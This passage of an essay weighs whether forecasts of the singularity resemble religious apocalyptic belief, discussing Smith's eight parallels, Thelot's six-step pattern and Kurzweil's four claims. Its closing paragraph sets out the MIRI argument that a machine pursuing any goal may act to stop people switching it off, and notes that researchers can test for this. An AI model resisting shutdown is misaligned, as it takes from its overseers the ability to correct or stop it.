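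These figures are invented, and other figures could favour the critic more. If only 10 per cent of the true forecasts looked religious, the chance would fall to 10 in 730, or about 1.4 per cent. For the comparison to be damaging, then, a critic has to show that true forecasts of total change hardly ever look religious. That seems unlikely, because any forecast of total change has to say that a very different order will replace the present one. If someone had told medieval peasants that their descendants would fly, speak across oceans and seldom bury a child, the peasants might well have thought this was a vision of heaven.

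Even the small reduction may be a mistake. Suppose a reader considers the claim that machines will end death by 2045 and gives it a 10 per cent chance. The idea of ending death is most of what makes the claim look religious, and she has already taken it into account. If she now lowers her estimate because the claim sounds religious, she counts the same fact twice. But she might reasonably change her estimate if she learned something new about the people making the claim, for instance that they expel members who ask questions.

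### Eight parallels

First Things' *The “Rapture” and the “Singularity” Have Much in Common* appeared on 20 May 2011, the day before the preacher Harold Camping expected the Second Coming. Its author, Wesley Smith, told transhumanists who were laughing at Camping that they lived in a glass house. He listed eight parallels:

- Both events will happen at a specific moment.
- Belief in both rests on faith, as the letter to the Hebrews defines it.
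- Believers in one accept religion, and believers in the other accept the "quasi religion" of scientism.
- Both offer hope of defeating death.
- Both begin a new age.
- Both lead eventually to peace and harmony.
- Both restore Eden. The lion will lie down with the lamb, and some transhumanists want to give animals moral agency.
- Both provide immortal bodies.

Some of these parallels are real, and Geraci identified several of them more carefully. But Smith had a lot of material to choose from, and few people believe everything in either column. To get peace and harmony, he has to skip Darby's tribulation and include what happens long afterwards. On the other side, he takes the improved animals from a transhumanist he heard at a conference. His example for the immortal bodies is Lee Silver, a Princeton biologist who predicted beings of pure mind in a book about genetic engineering.

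Other parallels are so broad that they fit many things that have happened. In 1944, a British family waiting for the war to end looked forward to a particular day, hoped for a victory they could not yet see, and expected it to bring peace and a new age. Their expectations match four of Smith's eight points, and the Allies won the war.

A long list of parallels can also easily arise by chance. Suppose a critic checks 30 features, and any two hopeful forecasts have a one-in-four chance of sharing each feature. He should expect seven or eight matches even if the forecasts are unrelated. If he publishes only the matches, his readers can't tell how many features he checked.

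Thelot matches AI to a six-step pattern: a spoiled world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to humanity's survival, an intervention and a utopia. Optimists hope for the utopia, and pessimists fear the threat to survival. Thelot joins the two into one story in which paradise requires the catastrophe, but people who expect AI to kill everyone do not expect anything good to follow. To show that the pattern also has secular forms, Thelot mentions scientists who divert an asteroid at the last second. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid to practise this, so the pattern also fits a sensible precaution.

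Defenders of the singularity have answered the comparison by listing ways it differs from the Rapture. They point out that God separates the faithful from everyone else at the Rapture, whereas a superintelligence would affect everyone alive, whatever they believed. Christians have to call the last days good even when they are terrible, but an AI that killed people would simply be bad. Belief in the Rapture comes from revelation, while the case for the singularity comes from published arguments. God brings about the Rapture, but humans would bring about the singularity and so need to be careful.

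Sceptics object to most of these differences. People who paid to have their bodies frozen might be revived when others are not, so some would be left behind. Many Christians think good works matter as well as faith, and some sects have believed they had to act to bring on the end. Many people who expect the singularity call it inevitable. Lutherans and Catholics also disagree about a great deal, but their churches are still related, so differences alone don't rule out a connection.

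Defenders can reply that very few people who expect a singularity have arranged to be frozen after death. They can also say that nearly everyone would like to avoid death, so two groups can both promise a way to avoid it without one having copied the other.

Both sides can list similarities and differences between the forecast and religion indefinitely, but most of these have nothing to do with whether machines will surpass people. For example, lacking a Last Judgment does not make a forecast more probable. The one relevant difference is that other people can check a published argument.

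### Four forecasts in one

Kurzweil predicts that machines will surpass human intelligence, that this will happen by a certain date, that people alive today can live forever, and that the result will be good. The comparison with religion affects each claim differently.

Resemblance to religion does little to weaken the claim about capability. Machines that design better machines do not look much like anything in 2 Baruch, and the evidence about them does not depend on anyone's hopes. Even if a critic showed that everyone who believed Good's argument was afraid of dying, the critic would still need to answer the argument and the results of tests that rival companies and outside evaluators run on AI systems. A sceptic has to explain why progress will stop or why machines will not be able to improve their own design, as Cegłowski tried to do in his inside arguments.

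Past failures count most against a forecast's date. People have long predicted that human-level AI was about twenty years away. That record is a reason to be suspicious of any single year, but not to assume that the event is far off, since people can also guess too late. Failed secular forecasts count too, such as the schedule for Berlin's new airport, which opened nine years late.

The forecast of personal immortality deserves the most suspicion. Nearly everyone wants it, so many people would believe in it whether or not it was coming, and their confidence should count for almost nothing. It also has much less independent evidence than the forecast of intelligent machines, and it depends on other claims being true. Suppose there is a one-in-two chance that machines surpass people by 2045, a one-in-five chance that they can then stop ageing or copy a mind, and a one-in-ten chance that a man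 who is now 78 is still alive to benefit. His chance of being saved in this way is one in a hundred. Better medicine in the meantime would improve his chance of living long enough, but he would need evidence that it was coming.

The comparison also helps to find a missing step in the claim that the result will be good. Ancient apocalyptic writers could promise a happy ending because they believed that God was good. Kurzweil's accelerating technology might explain why the machines would be powerful, but not why they would be kind. The MIRI reply says its case depends partly on the belief that something can grow more powerful without growing more benevolent. If that is right, anyone who promises a paradise has to explain how engineers will make the machines care about people.

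People who predict a catastrophe need an explanation too, and Cegłowski complains that the machines in their stories are evil by default. The MIRI reply gives an explanation that doesn't require the machine to be evil. A machine will usually achieve more of its goal, whatever that goal is, if it keeps running, so it may have a reason to stop people from switching it off. Researchers can test whether AI systems do this.
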